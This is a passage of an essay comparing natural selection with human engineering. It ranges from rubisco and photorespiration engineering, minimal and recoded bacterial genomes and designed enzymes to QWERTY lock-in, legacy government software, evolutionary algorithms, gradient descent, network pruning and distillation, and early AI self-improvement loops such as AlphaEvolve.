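Tcherkez and colleagues concluded that all rubiscos may be nearly perfectly adapted to the conditions inside their cells. Maize and other C4 plants fit this account. They concentrate carbon dioxide around their rubisco, so they need less specificity. Their enzyme is less specific than that of C3 plants (*S* is about 79) and faster (4.2 reactions per second compared with 3.2).

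Later work has weakened part of the argument. In the larger set of measurements examined by Flamholz, Prywes and colleagues (2019) in *Revisiting Trade-offs between Rubisco Kinetic Parameters*, the trade-off between speed and specificity looked weaker than before. But specificity (*S*) varied by only 30 per cent across the broad group of rubiscos that includes those of all land plants, and by less than 10 per cent among C3 plants. *S* is the enzyme's efficiency with carbon dioxide divided by its efficiency with oxygen, so if *S* stays fixed, doubling the efficiency with one gas also doubles it with the other. Flamholz and colleagues therefore still thought that chemistry tightly limits the enzyme, though through a different trade-off.

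Bouvier, Emms and colleagues (2021), in *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off*, objected that earlier comparisons had treated related species as independent cases. If 20 related grasses all have a fast rubisco that binds carbon dioxide weakly, they may have inherited both properties from one ancestor. When the researchers allowed for ancestry among 137 flowering plants, every trade-off shrank. The largest, between speed and affinity for carbon dioxide, accounted for 21 to 37 per cent of the variation. Shared ancestry had limited the enzyme's adaptation more than all the trade-offs combined, probably because its genes change so slowly. According to *Rubisco is evolving for improved catalytic efficiency and CO2 assimilation in plants*, over 98 per cent of other genes have evolved faster than the gene for rubisco's main part, but the enzyme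 is still improving.

If Bouvier and colleagues are right, evolution has been too slow to find better plant rubiscos, and engineers should be able to find them. But a weak correlation between the enzyme's traits across species does not rule out a chemical limit. Specificity varies so little among C3 plants that comparing them could easily miss a strong trade-off, so experiments that change the enzyme are better evidence.

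### What mutations do to rubisco

Prywes, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *A map of the rubisco biochemical landscape*, tested more than 99 per cent of the possible single amino-acid changes to a bacterial rubisco. They altered *E. coli* so that it could grow on glycerol only with a working rubisco, then grew bacteria carrying 8,760 variants together and measured which variants became more common. They found that 72 per cent of the changes were harmful and only about a dozen seemed to improve growth slightly. When they purified 11 of the improved variants, none worked faster than the original enzyme, so the bacteria had probably grown better because they produced more of it.

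By repeating the experiment at different concentrations of carbon dioxide, Prywes and colleagues also found a few mutations that strengthened the enzyme's affinity for the gas. In tests on purified enzymes, two of these mutations slowed the reaction roughly in proportion to the gain in affinity and left specificity unchanged. For example, an enzyme with twice the affinity but half the top speed would work no faster when carbon dioxide is scarce and half as fast when it is plentiful.

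The map suggests that this rubisco is close to a local optimum for speed, but it does not show whether several mutations together could make it faster or whether plant rubiscos behave the same way. Even so, a single mutation brought the bacterial enzyme's affinity to the edge of the range for plants and algae, although the bacterial and plant enzymes typically differ at more than 200 positions.

Nature might also contain a much faster rubisco that nobody had tested. Researchers had sequenced about 68,000 rubiscos but measured the speed of fewer than 200. *Rubisco is slow across the tree of life* (de Pins, Malbranke and colleagues, 2025) measured more than 250 others, chosen mainly to cover the neglected bacterial and archaeal forms. Their median speed was 7 reactions per second at 30°C, and no living species had a rubisco much faster than 30. The researchers also reconstructed the ancestor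 of one of the fastest groups, and its speed was 33. Most of the fast enzymes came from species that live with little oxygen or concentrate carbon dioxide, as expected if there is a trade-off between speed and affinity.

Rubisco has a reputation for slowness, and it is slow for an enzyme in the central pathways of metabolism. But its top speed is about average for enzymes overall, as Flamholz (2019) points out in the post *Revisiting tradeoffs between rubisco kinetic parameters*.

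Engineers have made some better enzyme variants by directed evolution, in which they mutate a gene, select the best results and repeat. Zhou and Whitney (2019), in *Directed Evolution of an Improved Rubisco*, obtained a bacterial rubisco that captured carbon 27 per cent faster with no loss of specificity, but cells were 40 per cent less able to assemble it. If the amount of working enzyme fell by the same proportion, the cell's total capacity to capture carbon would fall to 76 per cent of its original level (1.27 × 0.6).

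Hoffmann, Knave and colleagues (2026), in *The fitness landscape of a form II rubisco in a photosynthetic bacterium*, tested more than 17,000 variants of a rubisco from the bacterium *Gallionella*. They put the variants into a photosynthetic bacterium whose own rubisco they had almost switched off. The best variant reacted less with oxygen and supported faster growth than the starting version or the natural enzyme. But it captured carbon more slowly than the starting version, which was already 30 per cent slower than the natural enzyme. When the researchers put the best variant's six new mutations into the natural enzyme, the bacteria could not grow under the test conditions. Adding one more mutation that was helpful by itself also badly impaired growth.

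Designing combinations in advance was also difficult. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on their data and built 11 of the variants it ranked highly. Eight did not support growth, and only two did better than the starting version. Sign epistasis can therefore hinder designers too, even though they can make several changes at once.

Some gains seem real. Hoffmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on another *Gallionella* rubisco, in which laboratory selection reduced the enzyme's sensitivity to oxygen with little effect on its efficiency at capturing carbon. The modified enzyme worked better in air than the natural one. We would expect this gain from a changed trade-off, since the enzyme evolved in bacteria that live with little oxygen.

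If Tcherkez and colleagues are right, the challenge has no equally good answer for a rubisco that has long worked in air, and it is unsurprising that decades of attempts to improve it have mostly failed. The best evidence against their view comes from red algae. *Red Rubiscos and opportunities for engineering green plants* reports that some of these algae have highly specific rubiscos that give up less speed than green plants' enzymes do. Chemistry may therefore allow a better design that green plants could not evolve. Engineers cannot simply move a red-algal rubisco into green plants, because it needs helper proteins to assemble properly and green plants lack the right ones.

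### Changing what the plant does with carbon

Engineers can also leave rubisco unchanged and reduce the losses caused by its reaction with oxygen. This reaction produces glycolate, a two-carbon compound that is toxic if it accumulates. The plant recycles glycolate through photorespiration, a pathway that runs through three compartments of the cell. The pathway recovers three of every four carbon atoms, loses the fourth as carbon dioxide, and releases ammonia that the plant must recapture. Photorespiration reduces the yield of C3 crops by an estimated 20 to 50 per cent, depending on temperature.

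South and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Glycolate Metabolism Pathways Stimulate Crop Growth and Productivity in the Field*, gave tobacco plants a shorter route for breaking down glycolate. Their best design used one enzyme from a green alga and one from pumpkin to do this inside the chloroplast, the compartment where rubisco works. They also reduced the amount of a transporter that normally carries glycolate out of the chloroplast. The new route can turn all the glycolate's carbon back into carbon dioxide, while the natural route loses a quarter of it, but the new route releases the gas next to rubisco, which can capture it again. It also avoids the ammonia that the natural route produces. In field trials, the modified plants produced over 40 per cent more biomass than ordinary tobacco.

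Evolution's inability to make these changes explains part of this success. A wild plant would have had to acquire a suitable enzyme, send both enzymes to the chloroplast and reduce the transporter, all in a workable order, because *Arabidopsis* plants that lack the transporter grow poorly in ordinary air. Yet nobody has shown that the modified tobacco would leave more descendants in the wild. The trial measured leaves and stems on well-tended farmland, but a wild plant must produce seeds despite drought, insects and poor soil. Bouvier and colleagues note that rubisco's reaction with oxygen has some beneficial functions, so some of the gain may reflect a changed trade-off and a farmer's preference for biomass.

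Results in food crops are encouraging but smaller. Meacham-Hensold and colleagues reported in 2024 that potatoes with a similar bypass produced about 30 per cent more tuber mass in a field season with heatwaves. Shen and colleagues (2019) built a different bypass in rice from three of the plant's own enzymes. The plants grew larger, but how much extra grain they produced depended on the season, and a smaller share of their flowers set seed.

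A bolder approach is to replace rubisco's whole pathway. In 2016, Schwander and colleagues described the CETCH cycle, which captures carbon dioxide using 17 enzymes from nine organisms, including three the researchers had redesigned. Its central enzyme works several times faster than plant rubisco and does not react with oxygen. No natural organism is known to have this cycle, and a good explanation is that selection could not bring together enzymes from such distant branches of life. But the cycle ran in a test tube, where the researchers supplied purified enzymes and the compounds that power them. A living cell would have to make and repair all 17 enzymes and keep the cycle's intermediate compounds from interfering with the rest of its metabolism.

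In 2025, Lu and colleagues added a smaller synthetic cycle to living *Arabidopsis* plants without removing the natural one. The natural cycle makes three-carbon sugars, and a plant loses a third of their carbon when it converts them into the two-carbon units it uses to build fats. The added cycle makes two-carbon units without that loss, and can also use the glycolate that forms when rubisco reacts with oxygen instead of carbon dioxide. The modified plants grew to roughly two or three times the weight of ordinary ones and stored much more fat. This is a far larger gain than any bypass has produced, but *Arabidopsis* is a small weed and the researchers grew it indoors under controlled conditions, so the experiment cannot show whether a crop would yield more in a field. A plant that evolved where nitrogen or water limits growth may have little use for so much extra carbon. If so, fertiliser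 and irrigation have changed the trade-off.

### Genomes with fewer genes and fewer codons

If evolved genomes contain a lot of waste, engineers should be able to remove it without harm. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute tested this on *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that already had only 901 genes. In 2016 they announced a version with 473 genes, which has the smallest genome of any cell that can grow by itself in the laboratory. Several of their designs failed, partly because two genes can do the same job, so that removing either one is harmless but removing both kills the cell. The functions of 149 of the remaining genes were unknown.

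The minimal cell needed about three hours to divide, compared with one hour for the cell it came from. Moger-Reischer and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a Minimal Cell*, estimated that removing the genes had reduced fitness by more than half. They then let both kinds of cell evolve for 2,000 generations. The minimal cell regained all the fitness it had lost, and by that measure it adapted 39 per cent faster than the cell with the full set of genes. Cells with the full set also evolved to be 80 per cent larger, while the minimal cells stayed the same size.

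The challenge predicted the initial loss. Selection in a population of bacteria can remove even short stretches of useless DNA, so most of the genes that remained were probably useful. The researchers still met their goal, which was to make the simplest living cell, not the fastest-growing one. They kept it in a rich broth that supplied nutrients a wild cell would have to find or make. The recovery reflects less well on design, because random mutation and selection repaired in 2,000 generations a loss that the engineers had not known how to avoid. Evolution did this without restoring the missing genes, so most of the lost fitness was not an unavoidable result of having so few genes.

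Jason Chin's group rewrote the genetic code of *E. coli*. A codon is a group of three DNA letters that specifies an amino acid or marks the end of a protein. There are 64 codons but only 20 standard amino acids, so many codons have synonyms. *Escherichia coli with a 57-Codon Genetic Code* (Robertson et al., 2025) describes a strain that doesn't use seven of the codons. The group had to replace them with synonyms at more than 101,000 places in the genome. The cell makes the same proteins as before, but takes about four times as long to divide.

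The slow growth shows that codons with the same meaning are not fully interchangeable. A different codon can change how much protein the cell makes from a gene, and where two genes overlap, a change that is silent in one may alter the other. Some of the slowdown may come from mistakes that further work could correct, as happened with the minimal cell. The researchers also did not set out to make *E. coli* grow faster. They can reassign the unused codons to artificial amino acids, and an earlier strain with 61 codons became resistant to many viruses once the researchers removed the parts of the cell that read the missing codons.

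The project was worthwhile despite the loss of fitness because the engineers valued something other than fitness (value discordance). No bacterium had done it already because natural selection had no workable route to the change (incapacity). A cell that lost the ability to read a codon while still using it in thousands of genes would die, so selection could not make the change in one step. It could remove a codon gradually only if each replacement were nearly harmless. Some natural lineages have reassigned a codon or two, mostly where the genome is small or the codon is rare. An engineer can replace all the copies first and then remove the machinery that reads the codon.

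### Enzymes that never evolved

Computer-designed enzymes avoid the difficulty of improving on something selection has already refined. *Complete Computational Design of High-Efficiency Kemp Elimination Enzymes* (Listov et al., 2025) describes proteins for a reaction that no known natural enzyme evolved to perform. The best design differed from any natural protein at more than 140 positions. Its catalytic efficiency was above 10⁵ M⁻¹ s⁻¹ and it completed 30 reactions per second, slightly better than the typical natural enzyme on both measures. Earlier designs needed many rounds of laboratory evolution to approach this performance.

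However, this reaction is unusually easy to speed up, while the comparison with natural enzymes includes many harder reactions. Directed evolution has also done better. In 2013 Blomberg and colleagues reported that a designed enzyme for the same reaction completed about 700 reactions per second after 17 rounds of mutation and selection. Designers had used a model to find a good starting point, and selection then added improvements they had missed.

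Lauko and colleagues attempted a harder task in *Computational Design of Serine Hydrolases* (2025). Natural serine hydrolases split bonds in several steps, and earlier designs tended to stall after the first steps. The researchers checked each design against every step of the reaction, and their best enzyme reached an efficiency of about 2 × 10⁵ M⁻¹ s⁻¹. However, it achieved this on a reactive test compound, whereas many natural serine hydrolases can cut the much tougher bonds that hold proteins together.

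The challenge is easy to answer for the Kemp enzymes, because no organism is known to gain anything from the reaction, so selection had nothing to favour. The hydrolases are different because nature already has good ones, and so far designers have only approached natural performance on an easier version of the task. In both cases, the researchers measured a purified protein, but an enzyme in a cell must also fold reliably, avoid unwanted reactions and be available in the right amount.

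### Machines and animals

Machines built from scratch often do similar jobs to animals, using materials that selection never had. In 2020 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compared the energy efficiency of albatrosses and monarch butterflies with that of nine flying machines, and found that the most efficient fliers were animals. Rough estimates for an albatross and a jumbo jet show a fourfold gap. A nine-kilogram albatross flying at 15 metres per second uses perhaps 45 watts, so each joule carries one kilogram about three metres. A jumbo jet with an average weight of 330 tonnes burns about 11 kilograms of fuel per kilometre, so each joule carries one kilogram about 0.7 metres.

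This calculation leaves out the wind, which supplies much of the albatross's energy. The albatross also flies at about a seventeenth of the jet's speed, and airlines would not want a jet that took several days to cross the Atlantic, even if it used three-quarters less fuel. Airlines also have more fuel than any bird could find or carry. The jet's speed therefore reflects different goals and resources, and is not evidence that a bird wastes energy in flight.

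Solar panels capture sunlight much more efficiently than crops. A commercial panel converts more than 20 per cent of the light energy that reaches it into electricity, while a crop usually stores about 1 per cent as biomass over a year. Electricity is not a fuel, so Blankenship and colleagues (2011) made a fairer comparison by adding equipment that uses it to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. This combination still stored around 10 per cent of the light energy. A plausible explanation for the gap is that no organism could make a large crystal of purified silicon.

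*Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, describes informal comparisons that the AI researcher Paul Christiano made across a wider range of natural and human-made devices. The natural versions usually performed better. Cotra treated this as one reason to expect that an AI built with 2020 methods would need more computation than a brain to do the same work, and her central guess was about ten times as much. Such comparisons are a reasonable starting point when nothing better is available, but the results depend on which devices and measures are chosen. For example, the albatross comes out ahead on flight efficiency but the solar panel does better on solar energy, so an average of the two is a poor guide to a third technology.

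Most of these comparisons also leave out growth, repair and reproduction. A bird grows from an egg, heals small wounds, replaces its feathers and finds its own food, while a jet needs mines, factories and mechanics to build, repair and fuel it. An animal may be limited to weaker materials or slower processes because its cells must make everything at body temperature. Engineers can ignore that requirement when a separate factory makes the parts.

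## Do engineered and trained systems carry the same faults?

Jet aircraft and birds differ in their history as well as their materials. Dawkins imagined a jet engine evolving from a propeller engine one screw at a time, and points out that the real designers began with a blank sheet. They could change many parts together, and an unfinished engine could fail on a test bench without ending the project. They could also borrow from other machines. Frank Whittle's first jet engine, which ran in 1937, had a kind of compressor that engineers already used to force air into piston engines.

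Animals can rarely borrow in this way. Birds fly with feathers and bats with flaps of skin. In a deliberately fanciful example, Dawkins supposes that feathers would have been better for both, but that skin-flap mutations came first in the ancestors of bats. Once those ancestors had passable skin wings, they could no longer switch to feathers, whereas an engineer could copy the bird's design.

Designers have this freedom only if they control the whole product and can take it out of service. Many technologies grow out of separate decisions by thousands of people, and others have to keep working while engineers replace them. Such technologies can get stuck with an inferior design, much as a population can get stuck on a low fitness peak.

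### Keyboards and the price of switching

The usual English keyboard layout, QWERTY, dates from the 1870s. The inventor Christopher Sholes arrived at most of it by trial and error, trying to stop the metal arms of his typewriter from jamming. Other makers soon found ways round the jamming, and one rival keyboard had a row of ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the American industry was settling on QWERTY. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, gave three reasons:

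- A typewriter was useful only to someone trained on its layout, so machines and typists had to match.
- Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to employers, and each new machine made the layout more attractive to learners.
- Typists could not easily relearn their skill, while manufacturers could cheaply change their keys, so the machines adapted to the typists.

David compared the process to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose the urn holds one red ball and one blue, and each newcomer adds a ball at random, with each colour's chance proportional to the square of its number already there. The first ball added is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the odds of another red are four to one, and after a second red they are nine to one. One colour eventually takes over, and chance in the early additions largely determines which.

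The people involved could plan, but planning would not necessarily have helped. David noted that buyers who expected QWERTY to become the standard had a reason to choose it, even if they thought another layout was better. Nobody was in charge of the larger system of makers, employers, typists and typing schools.

Whether QWERTY was a bad choice is much less clear. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing on the Dvorak layout supposedly made up for the time spent retraining within ten days of full-time work. The navy reported that production rose by about 74 per cent, according to the Library of Congress (2023). But Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior.

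*Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in Reason, explains what was wrong with the navy's study of the Dvorak keyboard. Fourteen typists who switched to Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent, while 18 who practised on QWERTY improved by 28 per cent. But the navy measured the Dvorak group's improvement from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to hide almost half of the QWERTY group's improvement. Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

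The General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, commissioned a more careful test in 1956. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak as they had on QWERTY. With further practice they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, also call it a misconception that QWERTY is less efficient than its rivals.

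Dvorak may still have a small advantage. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced typists type common letter pairs on both layouts and found Dvorak 4 per cent faster. If that figure held for ordinary typing and retraining took 100 hours, a typist would have to type for about 2,600 hours to get the time back, which is about five years at two hours each working day. So even if QWERTY is slightly worse for a beginner, it could still be the sensible choice for someone who already knows it. The keyboard illustrates well how a technology gets locked in, but it is poor evidence that lock-in causes large losses.

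### Software that cannot stop

Old software is a more expensive example. The US Internal Revenue Service keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, a system from the late 1960s. The system relies on COBOL, a programming language that fewer and fewer people know, according to *Outdated and Old IT Systems Slow Government and Put Taxpayers at Risk*, a post from GAO, the federal audit office.

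The agency began replacing the system in 2009. According to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025), the agency had spent $2 billion on the replacement by September 2024 and expected to finish in fiscal year 2028. One intermediate milestone had slipped by nine years. In March 2025 the agency paused all its modernisation programmes to reconsider its priorities. In January 2026 Bogage reported in *IRS chief reorganizes tax agency days before filing season* that the agency was abandoning a plan to overhaul much of its old mainframe and would connect dozens of existing systems instead.

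Nearly all the agency's other programs depend on the master file, and the government cannot stop collecting taxes while programmers rebuild it. Like Dawkins's evolving engine, the system has to work at every stage. Unlike a lineage, programmers can build a new system alongside the old one and switch when it is ready. But the organisation has to pay for both systems, sometimes for years, before it sees any benefit. It also has to stick to the plan, and Bogage notes that the IRS had gone through six leaders before the current one.

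Starting afresh can also fail. The US Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned three attempts to modernise its health records after 2001, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025). It then bought a commercial replacement, and users at the first five sites were still generally dissatisfied in 2025. Old code often solves problems that nobody has written down, so a new design can lose those solutions, just as the engineers of the minimal cell removed genes whose importance they had not understood.

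### Evolution as an engineering tool

Engineers sometimes use selection on purpose. In an evolutionary algorithm, a computer generates random designs, scores them, copies the better ones with random changes, then repeats the scoring and copying.

NASA engineers used this method to design an antenna for the three small satellites of the Space Technology 5 mission, which flew in 2006. Each candidate was a set of instructions for extending and bending a wire, and a simulator estimated how well the resulting antenna would work. The winning antenna looked like a bent paper clip. Hornby, Lohn and colleagues reported that a pair of evolved antennas was 93 per cent efficient in tests, compared with 38 per cent for a conventionally designed pair. When NASA changed the planned orbit, the team changed how it scored candidates and evolved a new antenna in about a month. In nature, nobody sets the goal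 in advance, and there is no simulator in which thousands of designs can fail harmlessly.

In 1996, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could tell a signal of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. The algorithm arranged 100 cells on a chip whose components a computer can reconnect. Thompson left out the clock signal that engineers normally use to keep components in step. The computer tested every candidate on the real chip, and after about 5,000 generations one circuit could tell the two signals apart almost perfectly.

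Only about a third of the cells mattered. A few of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them, so it must have depended on some physical side effect. It also performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip, and it became unreliable outside the temperature range in which it had evolved.

A human engineer would normally suppress such side effects, which takes more components but lets the same design work on millions of chips. Thompson's circuit was efficient by the score he had set, but a manufacturer could not have used it. Every test had used the same small patch of silicon, so circuits lost no points for relying on its peculiarities. Thompson later evolved circuits that worked on several chips at different temperatures by testing candidates under those conditions. Any optimiser that evaluates designs only by their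 test results can produce the same fault, including the one that trains neural networks.

### How does gradient descent compare with natural selection?

A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In gradient descent, the training program measures the network's error on some examples and calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. The program then adjusts every parameter at once:

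new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

Suppose a model has two parameters, *x* and *y*, both starting at 0, and its error is (*x* − 3)² + (*y* + 1)². The error starts at 10, and the slopes are −6 for *x* and 2 for *y*. With a step size of 0.1, *x* becomes 0.6, *y* becomes −0.2, and the error falls to 6.4.

Mutation and selection would have to find helpful changes by trying them, which becomes impractical in a large network. With a billion parameters, calculating the gradient, which is the slope of the error with respect to every parameter, takes about three times as much work as measuring the error once. Testing each parameter separately would take a billion more measurements. Changing all the parameters at random would hardly help, because half of such changes increase the error, and the typical helpful one reduces it only about 1/30,000 as much as a small step of the same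 length down the gradient.

The contrast is less extreme for a sexual population, because selection can shift the frequencies of thousands of genes in one generation. Russell Lande showed in 1979 that the average traits of such a population respond to the slope of fitness, but only in directions with heritable variation. Selection therefore also follows a slope, though births and deaths give only a rough indication of it.

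Gradient descent, like natural selection, has no foresight. It calculates each update only from the slope at the current point, so it cannot plan to increase the error now in order to reduce it later. Some updates do increase the overall error, because each uses a random sample of examples, and this may carry a network over small bumps. Dawkins similarly suggested that periods of weak selection might let a lineage drift across a valley of lower fitness. Having many parameters also makes a network less likely to get stuck, just as having many possible mutations helps a population.

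Gradient descent still misses good solutions. In 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues reported that an image-recognition network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on the images used to train it. A better set of parameters must have existed, because the extra layers could have passed their input along unchanged. The researchers added connections that skip over layers, which made it easy to pass the input along, and then successfully trained networks with more than 100 layers. This change came from human foresight. Gradient descent could not have made it, because it only adjusts the parameters of a structure that somebody has already chosen.

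Like Thompson's algorithm, gradient descent does not account for anything missing from its examples, which is one reason adversaries can find inputs that fool trained networks.

### Learning that dies with the brain

Gradient descent starts each step with all the parameters from the previous step, whereas an animal inherits its parents' genes but almost nothing their brains learned. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that this makes evolution extraordinarily wasteful. He was responding to people who expect AI abilities to jump suddenly, as human abilities did.

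Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. In most species, death then erases nearly all of this learning, and selection makes one slight change to the gene pool. Humans began to avoid some of this loss by passing on knowledge through culture. Pope calculates that if culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. He thinks that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run rather than millions of short-lived networks.

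The calculation probably exaggerates the loss, because it counts updates rather than useful knowledge. Most of what a brain learns is either learned by every other brain too, such as how to walk, or useful only locally, such as where a squirrel has buried its nuts. Preserving a billion separate lessons in walking would add little to preserving one. Treating a generation of selection as equivalent to one update in one brain is also misleading, because each generation of selection draws on the lives of the whole population.

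Learning can also affect which genes spread, even though what is learned is not inherited. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed this in 1987 with simulated organisms that had 20 connections. Only one of the roughly one million possible combinations of settings brought any benefit, so selection alone had no partial improvements to favour. When the organisms could set some of their connections by trial and error during life, those born with more of the correct settings found the right combination sooner and left more offspring, so the correct settings spread through the population.

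AI developers also throw learning away. Pope concedes that they train each new model from scratch, but argues that reusing the old computation would save little, because each leading model uses far more than the last. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used only 11 per cent as much as the newest. This is a good answer for training, but it ignores what a model learns while people are using it. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so whatever it discovers in a conversation is lost unless somebody saves it in notes or trains a later model on it. Pope is probably right that nature wastes more learning than AI developers do, but these losses make the difference smaller than in his figures.

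### How much of a trained network is surplus?

Many trained networks are larger than they need to be. Frankle and Carbin tested this in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). They trained small image-recognition networks, removed the connections with the smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. Networks with a fifth to a tenth of the original connections, or fewer, matched the accuracy of the full ones. When the same sparse networks started from new random values, they learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy.

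Frankle and Carbin compared the full network to a large batch of lottery tickets, a few of which happen to win. They could identify the winners only by training the whole network first. The surplus connections were therefore useful during training, even though the finished network did not need them.

Training often leaves surplus connections in a neural network because the error it minimises usually does not include memory or electricity use. Surplus DNA, by contrast, persists in animals because it uses too little energy for selection to act on. A designer can remove surplus connections after training, or include a penalty for them in the measure that training minimises.

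Whole layers can be surplus too. In 2024, Gromov and colleagues removed up to about half the layers of Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and briefly retrained the rest. The model's scores on question-answering tests hardly fell until a critical share of the layers was gone, and then dropped to the level of guessing. Other models reached that point much sooner, in some cases after losing only a fifth of their layers.

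More recent work has tested how much precision the parameters need. Language models usually store each parameter in 16 bits, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), Liu and colleagues found that models trained to reason through problems lost almost no accuracy when stored in four bits per parameter, which would shrink a 70-billion-parameter model to about 35 gigabytes. Below four bits, there was a serious risk of losing accuracy, especially on harder problems. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2024 that rounding the parameters does more damage to models trained on more data. Longer training may therefore use some of the spare precision.

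Some large models consist partly of "experts", sub-networks of which only a few are active at a time. Lasby and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could remove half the experts from two very large models with almost no loss in writing code or using software tools. A model may still lose other abilities, because researchers decide which experts to keep by running the model on sample tasks, which may not test those abilities.

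In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a large one. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1, using about 800,000 examples to train smaller models that other developers had released. The table gives the scores that DeepSeek reported, in per cent, on a mathematics competition and a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Parameters | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA Diamond) |
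|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Distilled | 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 |

A model one-twentieth the size of R1 scored 7 points lower than R1 in mathematics and 9 points lower in science. The smallest model lost most of R1's ability, given that guessing alone would score 25 per cent on the science questions. The mathematics competition has only 30 problems, so small differences in its scores mean little. R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each word it processes, so distillation saves more memory than computation.

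DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by trial and error, without copying R1's answers, and it scored only 47 per cent in mathematics. A network of that size can clearly be much more skilled than this training made it. A designer can therefore improve a trained system by copying from a better one, whereas Dawkins's bats could not copy from birds.

### How much slack did earlier methods contain?

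Improvements in training methods are another measure of waste. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) analysed models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a four-year-old method needs 64 times as much computation as a current one to perform equally well. The estimated range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which would put that figure between about 11 and nearly 800. In December 2025, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, and their co-authors put many different tests on one scale and estimated a somewhat faster rate, also with wide uncertainty.

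People made most of these gains by changing the structure of networks, the training data or the training procedure, although AI systems that search for better code now do some of this work. Nobody has calculated the minimum computation that a given ability requires, so we cannot infer from the rate of past improvement how much inefficiency remains.

The amount of slack also depends on the size of the project. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that AI methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations in small networks and added published estimates for others, they could account for less than a 100-fold improvement. Much of the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows as developers use more computing power. A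 researcher with a single graphics card in 2012 would therefore have gained far less than 22,000-fold from today's methods.

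## What have self-improving AI systems improved so far?

People found most of the savings in AI training described so far. Since 2025, AI systems have found some too, including a few systems that rewrite parts of themselves. Most of the self-rewriting systems change only their scaffold, the code around an AI model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. Others change the code that trains models, and a few change a model's parameters. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the field in a similar way and notes that changes to a scaffold are usually faster to make and easier to reverse than changes to a model.

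### Selection with informed variation

Most of these systems run the same loop:

1. Keep an archive of programs with their scores. It often starts with one simple program.
2. Pick a parent from the archive, usually favouring high scores.
3. Give a language model the parent's code, often with a record of something it failed to do, and ask for a change.
4. Run the changed program on test tasks and score it.
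5. Add it to the archive if it passes, then go back to step 2.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens the loop to natural selection. In this comparison, the language model supplies the mutations, and the fitness function is a test, usually written by the user. The main difference is in step 3. Mutations in DNA do not arise because they would be useful, whereas a language model can read the program, work out why it failed and propose a fix. A function of 1,000 characters has about 94,000 possible single-character changes, most of which would stop it from running, and the model can skip nearly all of these. It can also change fifty lines at once, so it can combine two changes that are useless on their own without the billion-generation wait calculated earlier for a population crossing a fitness valley.

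The model's reasons are often wrong, so the system still has to test each change and discard many. The loop therefore combines design and selection.

In the early 1980s, long before language models, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO modified and tested its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues cite a criticism that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. Today's systems have automated much of that work, but people still choose how to test the results.

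### Better algorithms and cheaper computing

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It uses Google's Gemini language models to improve programs for problems whose answers a computer can check.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The method taught in school takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications rather than eight, and using his method twice handles the 4×4 case with 49. Programs can split a large matrix into blocks and apply AlphaEvolve's method again at each level. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns has five levels, so this takes about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method ((48/49)⁵ ≈ 0.90). A real program may gain much less, because such methods also need extra additions and memory.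 A method from 1970 needs only 46 multiplications for the 4×4 case, but programs cannot apply it level by level because it does not work when the entries are themselves matrices.

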